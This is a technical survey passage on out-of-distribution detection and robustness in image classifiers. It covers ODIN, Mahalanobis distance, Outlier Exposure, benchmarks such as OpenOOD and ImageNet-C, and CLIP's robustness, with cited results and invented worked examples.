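A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Researchers can compute likelihoods from it, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports that even exact likelihoods have the same limitations as those of earlier models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that diffusion likelihoods also depend strongly on image complexity, and that correcting for this gave results comparable to the best generative detectors of the time. Javid and colleagues could not confirm the benefit of this correction. Across 12 pairs of datasets, subtracting input complexity lowered the average AUROC of diffusion likelihoods from 58.4% to 57.6%.

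*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that most of the earlier repairs reduce everything a model has learned to one or a few likelihood values. Many diffusion detectors avoid likelihood. They add noise to an image, have the model remove it and measure the error, assuming that the model will restore familiar images more accurately. The best detector of this kind in the 2026 comparison averaged 82%.

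Reconstruction error can also be lower for foreign images than for training images, as Javid and colleagues prove for a simple case. Suppose the training data consist of two clusters, at −1 and +1, and the foreign data lie at 0. Heavy noise hides which cluster a training point came from, so the model's best estimate is close to 0. The squared error is then about 1 for the training data and about 0 for the foreign data. With less noise, the model can identify the right cluster, and the foreign data again have the higher error.

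Their detector, DUO, therefore also measures how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the input. In the example, the response is strongest near 0, because a small shift in either direction changes which cluster is more probable. DUO combines this sensitivity with reconstruction error and weights the two using only normal images. Its average AUROC was 90%, compared with 84% for the next best method, and it took 0.28 seconds per image instead of 9.5.

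DUO reached an AUROC of 99% for CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the pair that began this line of research. But with a model trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 66% for CIFAR-10 photographs and only 54% for celebrity faces.

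## Detectors that use perturbations, features and training outliers

A generative model can detect foreign images without a classifier, but most systems that need a detector already have a classifier. In 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed three ways to use the classifier to detect foreign inputs better than its maximum softmax probability (MSP) does. ODIN raises the softmax temperature and slightly alters the input, the Mahalanobis detector measures distances between the network's internal features, and Outlier Exposure retrains the network on examples of foreign data. All three beat MSP by a wide margin in their first tests, but the margins shrank or disappeared in other researchers' stricter tests.

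### A high temperature and a small push

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which works on an already trained classifier. It first computes the softmax at a temperature T:

Sᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T),

where fᵢ(x) is the logit of class i. It then shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top class's probability S:

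x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).

Finally, it runs the altered image x̃ through the network and flags the original if the new top probability is below a threshold.

With three or more classes, unlike with two, the temperature can change how confidence ranks the inputs, as in this invented example.

| Image | Logits (dog, cat, truck) | Top probability, T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
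| Dog | 10, 8, 0 | 88% | 46% | 33.47% |
| Foreign | 6, 3, 3 | 91% | 40% | 33.40% |

At a temperature of 1, the dog gets the lower score because "cat" is a close second. At a high temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 6 for the dog and 3 for the foreign image. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in a real network, where a photograph of a dog had a high logit for "cat" and much lower ones for "car" and "truck". They often used a temperature of 1,000, while Salehi and colleagues note that calibration needs a much lower one. ODIN's scores all end up close to 1 divided by the number of classes, so they can be used to rank inputs but not as probabilities.

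The pixel shift resembles an adversarial attack in reverse, because it makes the classifier more confident in the answer it has already given. To a first approximation, it raises log S by ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. If two images score 60% and have gradient sums of 200 and 50, an ε of 0.001 raises their scores to about 73% and 63%. Liang and colleagues observed that normal images tend to have larger gradients than foreign ones with the same score, so the shift widens the gap between the two groups' scores.

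For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut the share of Tiny ImageNet images that passed as normal (the FPR95) from 34.7% to 4.3%. For a Wide ResNet, the share fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%. ODIN barely helped when the foreign images closely resembled the training data. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and treated the other 20 as foreign, the FPR95 fell from 84.1% to 81.1%.

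### Distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the activity in the layer just before the logits, a list of numbers f(x) called features. They averaged the features of the training images in each class c to get a class mean μ_c, and calculated one covariance matrix Σ for the spread of features around these means. The score of a new input is

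M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. This distance counts a deviation as large if it is large compared with the usual spread in that direction.

Suppose a cat-dog classifier has only two features. The cat mean is at (0, 0) and the dog mean is at (10, 0). Within each class, the features vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The squared distance is then the squared difference in the first feature divided by 4, plus the squared difference in the second divided by 0.25.

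| Input | Features | Ordinary distance to cat mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Softmax confidence in "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual cat | (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 99.3% |
| Aeroplane | (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | 99.9996% |

The aeroplane is closer than the cat to the cat mean in ordinary distance, but it is four standard deviations away in a direction in which cats hardly vary. Softmax assigns higher confidence to the aeroplane than to the cat because the second feature has the same average for cats and dogs, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

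The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. If they do, the class probabilities take the softmax form. Lee and colleagues took this as a reason to expect Gaussian features in a trained softmax network, though features with other distributions can also produce softmax outputs. As evidence, they showed that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the network's own predictions.

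They added two refinements, a pixel shift like ODIN's and a weighted sum of scores from several layers. The table shows how many house-number images (SVHN) each version detected with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, at a threshold that let 95% of normal images through.

| Detector | House numbers detected |
|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 54.5% |
| With pixel shift | 92.3% |
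| With several layers | 91.5% |
| With both | 96.4% |

The distance alone did worse than ODIN, so the method's advantage in this test came from the refinements, which have settings that someone must choose.

### Training on outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took a more direct approach. A classifier has no particular reason to be uncertain about a teapot, so they gave it one by training it on a large, varied set of outliers. A grant from the Future of Life Institute supported the work. For a classifier that gives class y the probability f_y(x), the loss is

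E_in[−ln f_y(x)] + λ E_out[H(U; f(x′))].

The first term is the usual loss on normal images x. The second is the cross-entropy H between the uniform distribution U and the classifier's output, averaged over outliers x′. It is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With three classes, H is 1.10 for an even split and 3.08 for an output of 98%, 1% and 1%. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

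For classifiers of small images, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of photographs from the web. The results below are averages over many foreign datasets, with MSP as the detector both before and after this training. Hendrycks and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of normal images the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the foreign ones, which reverses the definition Liang and colleagues use.

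| Training data | False alarms, before | After | AUROC, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

The training also helped with outliers unlike those used in training. A house-number classifier trained on natural photographs got better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs. Text classifiers trained on sentences from Wikipedia improved as well, and the AUROC for one set of newsgroup posts rose from 82.7% to 97.7%.

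The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. About 50,000 outliers worked nearly as well as the full collection, but a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Normal images with added noise didn't work as outliers either, because the network learned to recognise the noise. Realistic generated images were less useful than real photographs.

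Outlier Exposure also reduced a failure in which generative models assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to their own training images. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a PixelCNN++ model of CIFAR-10 with a penalty that applied unless an outlier's negative log likelihood exceeded a normal image's by at least one unit per pixel. The AUROC for house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%, and the average over eight out-of-distribution datasets rose from 65.8% to 83.7%. After fine-tuning, a threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers would still have falsely flagged 87% of normal images.

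### Tuning on the test outliers

ODIN's results depend on information that a developer would not have. For each foreign dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images, chose the temperature and ε that worked best on them, and tested on the rest. As *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out, this produces a separate ε for each foreign dataset. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant. Lee and colleagues also tuned on 1,000 images from each foreign dataset, but they repeated their tests tuning on adversarial images instead. The shares of house numbers detected with a ResNet are as follows.

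| Detector | Tuned on | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No tuning | 32.5% | 20.3% |
| ODIN | House numbers | 86.6% | 62.7% |
| ODIN | Adversarial images | 40.3% | 12.2% |
| Mahalanobis | House numbers | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| Mahalanobis | Adversarial images | 75.8% | 41.9% |

ODIN lost nearly all its advantage on CIFAR-10 and did worse than MSP on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis detector kept more of its advantage, and its performance hardly dropped on some other out-of-distribution datasets.

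Hendrycks and colleagues tuned λ on data separate from the test outliers. They also removed the CIFAR photographs from their training outliers, but a collection of that size probably still contained other pictures of the same kinds of object. In that case, the classifier had trained on some of the classes that the test treated as unknown.

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) proposed a test with three datasets to measure how much such advance knowledge matters. A detector learns from normal data and one set of outliers, which it uses to choose its threshold and other settings. The test then uses a second set of outliers that is new to the detector. Shafaei and colleagues ran over 10,000 experiments on combinations of image datasets, with equal numbers of normal and foreign images, so guessing would be right half the time.

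A network trained to tell normal images from the first set of outliers was almost perfect on new images from the same two datasets. On the second set of outliers, its average accuracy fell to 68%. In general, the more freely a method could adapt to the first set, the more the usual two-dataset test overstated its accuracy. ODIN was the best method on larger and more complex images, but every method's average accuracy there was below 80%. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles did worse than a simple classifier trained on the logits.

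These figures reflect errors in the threshold as well as in the ranking. A detector that ranks all foreign images correctly can still lose accuracy if a threshold that suits one set of outliers doesn't suit another. The results therefore look worse than AUROCs would, but a developer also has to set a threshold without knowing the outliers in advance. Shafaei and colleagues didn't test the Mahalanobis detector or Outlier Exposure.

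### Results under common rules

OpenOOD, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests every detector on the same networks and foreign datasets. Developers may tune on a set of foreign images, but the classes in that set must not appear in the test. The same rule applies to training outliers, since an overlap would turn the task into ordinary classification. OpenOOD excludes the resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN that Liang and colleagues used, because those images contain artefacts. The table gives AUROCs first on "near" foreign datasets, which are harder to detect, and then on "far" ones. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

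| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% / 88.0% | 79.9% / 79.3% | 80.3% / 91.7% | 74.8% / 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% / 89.7% | 58.7% / 69.4% | 61.9% / 74.7% | 55.4% / 74.3% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8% / 96.0% | 88.3% / 81.4% | 84.8% / 89.0% | Not tested |

ODIN was worse than MSP on all four near tests but better on three of the far ones. The Mahalanobis detector was worse than MSP on every test, and on the near ImageNet test it was close to guessing. The version that combines several layers, which had performed best in the original paper, scored 49.7% there. Relative Mahalanobis distance, a later correction that subtracts the input's distance to the training data as a whole, raised the score to 77.0%.

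Outlier Exposure kept a clear lead on the CIFAR datasets, though the test may favour it somewhat because its training outliers were ImageNet photographs and one of the near datasets, Tiny ImageNet, comes from the same source. On ImageNet-200, it led by only 1.5 points on near datasets and trailed slightly on far ones. Zhang and colleagues left it out of the full ImageNet test because outliers that don't overlap with the test classes are hard to find when a classifier covers 1,000 classes, a difficulty that a developer with a broad classifier would share.

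### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

A detector can do well on OpenOOD and still be of little use to the system it protects. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, consider runtime monitors, components that discard a network's unsafe predictions before the rest of a system acts on them. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs that it gets right,

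D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. The ideal monitor rejects everything outside this scope and nothing inside it. An ideal OOD detector makes two kinds of mistake by this standard. It rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model would have classified correctly, which makes the system less available, and it accepts familiar inputs that the model gets wrong, which makes it less safe.

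In one of their examples, a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 93.7% on normal test images, 80.4% at double brightness and 37.9% at quadruple brightness. Suppose a system receives 100 normal images and 100 at double brightness, and a perfect OOD detector rejects all the bright ones. About 80 of the 100 rejected predictions would have been right. The detector would catch about 20 errors and miss about 6 on the normal images, or roughly a quarter of all errors.

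The example also shows that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary, since nobody can say at what brightness a photograph of a cat stops belonging to the training distribution. For unknown classes, the boundary is clearer and the model can't be right, so rejecting too many inputs is no longer a problem, but errors on familiar inputs still are.

Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors, including MSP and the Mahalanobis detector, on 27 foreign datasets with two networks. These included new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. They found that very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by OOD detection did not identify the best one for catching errors. Monitors also improved when the researchers removed misclassified training images before fitting the monitors, so that they didn't learn to treat errors as normal.

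*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to a vision system for landing aircraft, adopts this distinction. It widens the scope to inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. This suits tasks such as estimating a position, where no answer is exactly right. However, the criterion counts accepting a lucky guess as correct, even though an engineer might prefer a warning when the model has no good basis for its answer.

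### The cat, the dog and the aeroplane

Guérin and colleagues question whether OOD detection is the right goal, and Li and colleagues argue that these detectors can't reliably achieve it. Their reason is that training only on normal classes doesn't require a classifier to learn what separates those classes from everything else.

Their main example is a classifier of cats and dogs. Training rewards it for learning features that distinguish the two animals, such as ear shape, but not features that distinguish both from aeroplanes, so it may not learn any of the latter. If part of an aeroplane happens to resemble a cat's ear, the network may produce features typical of cats and confidently classify the aeroplane as a cat, even though the rest of it looks nothing like one. The MSP score is then high and the Mahalanobis distance is not unusual, so both detectors accept the aeroplane.

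In the two-dimensional example above, the Mahalanobis detector caught the aeroplane only because the network had kept a second feature that didn't help it tell cats from dogs. Without that feature, the aeroplane would have been exactly at the cat mean.

Li and colleagues conclude that the detectors measure the wrong things. MSP measures only uncertainty about the label, and distance scores measure only how unusual the features are for the classifier. Both can therefore miss an input from another distribution if it has a clear label and ordinary features, and flag a normal input that has neither.

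To show that this happens in practice, they trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 54%. Logit-based scores failed in a similar way for ImageNet classifiers, which were as confident on pictures of striped textures as on normal photographs.

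They also estimated how much of the error better detectors could remove. For each of several ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both normal and foreign images. Even the oracle couldn't fully separate the two on the hardest foreign dataset, so the features seemed to lack some of the necessary information. The rest of the gap came largely from irrelevant features. When they limited the Mahalanobis detector to the most useful directions in feature space, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, choosing those directions required foreign images, and the best directions for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

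Lee and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance beat ordinary distance on CIFAR-10, but a result from Li and colleagues challenges the method. They gradually replaced the measured covariance of a ResNet-50's ImageNet features with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into ordinary distance. As they did, the model of the features fit the normal data less and less well, but detection steadily improved.

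Outlier Exposure supplies some of the missing information. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it. It improved detection of images from most other datasets, though not of handwritten digits. However, it lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. A network that has learned to be uncertain about a wide range of pictures may also become uncertain about an unusual picture of a dog. In the OpenOOD tests, Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by less than half a percentage point, so a developer who checked only those could miss the problem.

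Adding an "other" class has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Performance improved slowly with model size. Even with DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on images from the internet, the oracle had an error above 5% on the hardest dataset, and the best practical detector did worse.

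Although the argument shows that these detectors come with no guarantee, they can still be useful. Foreign photographs tend to produce weaker and less typical features, which is why the AUROCs in the OpenOOD table are mostly well above 50%. A detector could also in principle do better than the oracle by drawing a curved boundary between normal and foreign features, since the oracle's boundary is flat.

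Some of the reported failures may not matter by Guérin and colleagues' standard either. In one test, uncertainty scores were used with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they missed more than 95% of the examples from a second dataset. But that dataset contains the same kind of question with the same possible answers, so accepting many of those examples may have been correct.

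Li and colleagues recommend that developers first decide whether they want a model to handle unfamiliar data or to flag it. A hospital with a new scanner may benefit more from a model that still reads the images correctly than from one that rejects them all.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to their paper with evidence that some detectors fail because of faulty tests. One detector had an AUROC of 33% on scanned documents, worse than guessing. The test counted memos as out-of-distribution, although the classifier's training data and the detector's sample of normal documents both included them. When Balachandran removed the memos from that data and retrained the classifier and detector, the AUROC rose to 91%. A check for this fault on 24 standard pairs of datasets flagged only one, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes that flag to the difficulty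 of the pair.

The gap between detectors and oracles remained after the fault was corrected. Across 19 corrected tests, Balachandran measured how a network's features changed when parts of the network were switched off. A linear classifier with access to foreign examples could identify them from these changes with an AUROC of 87% to 100%. No detector that learned only from normal data matched this classifier, and the more elaborate detectors were no better overall than plain Mahalanobis distance.

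## Measuring accuracy on corrupted and newly collected images

A self-driving car in fog needs a model that stays accurate more than it needs a warning that the input is unfamiliar. From 2019, researchers built test sets to measure accuracy under such shifts in the input. Accuracy on them rose over the following years, mostly because of better networks and broader training data, and less because of methods designed for robustness.

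### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

ImageNet-C is a set of corrupted ImageNet photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, with support from a Future of Life Institute grant. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including camera noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Every classifier is tested on the same images, so the benchmark measures average performance, unlike an adversarial attack, which is designed to find the worst case for one classifier. Developers shouldn't train on these corruptions, because the aim is to measure how well a network handles new ones. Other researchers soon used the same corruptions to test uncertainty estimates.

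Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. If E(s, c) is a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions. A second measure, the relative corruption error, subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it compares how much accuracy the two networks lose. The following error rates for fog are invented.

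| Network | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum over severities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 90% | 370 |
| Newer network | 24% | 30% | 42% | 56% | 70% | 82% | 280 |

The newer network's corruption error is 280/370, or 76%. Subtracting five times each network's clean error leaves 160 for the newer network and 150 for AlexNet, so the relative corruption error is 107%. The newer network makes fewer mistakes in fog, but fog raises its error rate by an average of 32 percentage points, compared with 30 for AlexNet.

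Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same pattern in real networks.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter, but the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that higher clean accuracy explained most of the improvement. The last three networks are exceptions. DenseNet-121, for example, makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones. DenseNets and ResNeXts combine more features than a ResNet does, and the researchers suggest that this redundancy and their greater size make them more stable.

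### A cat with elephant skin

Networks are fragile partly because they rely on texture, which noise and snow easily disrupt. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this reliance on texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. A ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence. They showed 1,280 such images to people and networks. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22% of the time.

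A network can do fairly well on ImageNet without learning shapes. One that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted every training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which removed the original texture but mostly kept the shape. On these images the patch network's score fell to 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape 81% of the time.

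Training on both ordinary and repainted images lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%, although the training images included none of the corruptions. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 74.6%, so better general accuracy can't explain the lower mCE.

### A second ImageNet test set

Damaged photographs are an artificial test, but accuracy can also fall on new, unaltered photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They collected images from Flickr, mostly from the same period, and asked paid online workers which ones showed a given class. They chose 10,000 images that workers had selected about as often as the original ones.

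| Network | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. A straight line predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

A model that scored 70% on the original set would score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%.

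Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to small differences in how they had selected the new images. When they used only the images that workers selected most often, average accuracy was two points higher than on the original set. They also found little sign that models had overfit to the original test images, which researchers had been using to tune models for almost a decade. Overfitting should have made the newest models lose the most accuracy, but they tended to lose slightly less than older ones.

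Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was biased. A selection rate based on about ten workers is noisy, and some images passed because the workers who rated them happened to be generous. The new set therefore contained harder images than Recht and colleagues had intended. After Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the rates and corrected for the bias, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. The drop is weaker evidence of fragile models than it first seemed, though the correction doesn't change the finding about rankings.

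### Photographs that fooled a ResNet

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) deliberately collected unaltered photographs that are hard for image classifiers. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes and discarded every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, from which they eventually picked 80 clear ones. The full dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs. They estimate that people classify about 90% of these correctly.

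Many of the mistakes came from backgrounds and textures. For example, networks associated snow with shovels and leafy branches with a species of monkey. Networks that weren't used to select the images also failed, so the weakness wasn't specific to one model. The table compares several ways to improve on an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Network or change | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% |
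| Adversarial training | 1.7% |
| Repainted training images | 2.3% |
| CutMix, which pastes parts of images into others | 7.3% |
| Pretraining on about ten times as much data | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-152, a larger and newer design | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a Vision Transformer | 28.2% |

Training on repainted images, which had helped a lot with corruptions, made almost no difference here. The largest gains came from newer model designs, although DeiT's training also included strong image augmentation. A companion dataset, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence even though they belong to classes it was not trained on. MSP was about as good as guessing at detecting them.

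Selecting images this way exaggerates both the failure and the later progress. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that once a network was more accurate than ResNet-50, each further percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Some of the photographs were hard mainly for networks about as accurate as ResNet-50.

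### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

Taori and colleagues wanted to separate robustness from general quality. They define a model's effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same acc₁. By the line above, a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet should score 68.6% on the new test set. If it scores 70%, its effective robustness is 1.4 points.

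The study compared 204 models, 86 of which used some robustness method. On natural shifts, most of these methods gave little or no effective robustness. Effective robustness to corruptions was also a poor predictor of effective robustness on the new ImageNet test set, with a correlation of only 0.24. Training on much more data helped more consistently, but the best such model reduced the accuracy drop on that test set only from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network, trained on 300 million images, showed no benefit.

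These tests used everyday photographs, mostly from the web. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) instead collects ten datasets from practical applications, such as finding tumours in tissue from a new hospital or identifying animals in photographs from cameras in new places. In one task, a model that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Existing methods for handling shift didn't close the gaps. However, the researchers chose datasets on which shift substantially reduced performance and left out others on which it didn't, including one of driving scenes from different locations, so WILDS can't show how often shift is harmful in practice.

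In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) then trained more than 3,000 models to test how far the straight-line pattern extends. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 when accuracy on ordinary data perfectly predicts accuracy on shifted data.

| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| New ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.984 |
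| Animal cameras in new places, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Animal cameras in new places, other models | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | No clear line |

A simple model explains why such lines can occur. Suppose a classifier gives each image a score, the scores follow a bell curve, and the classifier is right when the score is positive. If the average score is two standard deviations above zero, the classifier is right 97.7% of the time. A shift that doubles the standard deviation of the scores leaves the average one standard deviation above zero, and accuracy falls to 84%. For a weaker classifier that starts at one standard deviation, accuracy falls from 84% to 69%. The shift halves the number of standard deviations between the average and zero for both classifiers, so they keep their order, and a classifier's ordinary accuracy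 determines its shifted accuracy.

This requires the shift to affect all classifiers in the same proportion. Plain Gaussian noise doesn't do that, because it is equally strong in every direction, while real images vary much more in some directions than in others. Classifiers that rely on different directions therefore lose different amounts of accuracy. When Miller and colleagues used noise that varied in the same way as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

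The hospital data are the most worrying exception. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals had accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on tissue from the new one. Strong data augmentation reduced this variation but did not eliminate it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the relationship can reverse. If some training labels are wrong and the data contain irrelevant features, models that memorise the errors can do better on ordinary data and worse on shifted data.

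### The jump with CLIP

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions, departed furthest from the line. It can classify photographs without training on ImageNet by comparing each one with a written description of every class. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that this method reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and under natural shifts by up to 75%.

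The benefit mostly disappeared when the researchers fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly. A developer who tested only on ImageNet would have missed that drop.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested what made CLIP robust. It ruled out the size of the dataset, the use of language and the training loss as the main cause, and concluded that the robustness came mostly from the kind of images CLIP had trained on. CLIP's developers had cautioned that the approach relies on the hope that "all data will be effectively in-distribution", and they gave an example where it fails. The training data contained almost no images like the handwritten digits in MNIST, and CLIP classified only 88%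 of those digits correctly, fewer than a simple linear model working on raw pixels.

### Robustness in 2026

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A are still in use, for example in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), and corruption still greatly reduces accuracy. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a CLIP model averaged 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, with 55% on images with altered brightness and 13% on images with Gaussian noise. The paper tested methods that adjust the model during use, and the best raised the average to 26.3%. Systems newer than CLIP have similar trouble. *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) presents a system that labels the regions of an image. Its score fell from 82.3 under the mildest Gaussian noise to 47.5 under the strongest. It still did better than an earlier system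 on corrupted images, because it scored higher on clean images and lost less to corruption.

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary edit, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness. The models' internal descriptions of the images were generally not robust to these edits, which reduced accuracy in applications that relied on those descriptions. Fine-tuning improved robustness without making the models less useful.

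Among models that answer questions about images, more capable ones aren't reliably more robust. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that their robustness to corruption does not depend simply on the number of parameters. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation with 14 corruptions and seven benchmarks, in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated.

### What counts as a safety gain

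Much of the robustness that image models gained after 2019 came from better architectures and broader data, which developers had commercial reasons to pursue anyway. Higher accuracy in fog or on new photographs is therefore weak evidence that a safety method works. The method's developers need to show that it improves accuracy on such images beyond that of an ordinary model that does equally well on normal images. Critics also ask whether robustness research mainly advances capability.

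Some robustness methods pass this test. Training on repainted images reduced errors on corrupted images but slightly lowered accuracy on clean ones. Taori and colleagues also examined ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R without extra training data. But the hospital results show that neither success on one shift nor high ordinary accuracy guarantees much about performance on a different shift. A developer who wants to claim that a tumour classifier is safe at a new hospital needs to test it on labelled tissue images from that hospital.

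## The 2019 test of uncertainty methods under increasing shift

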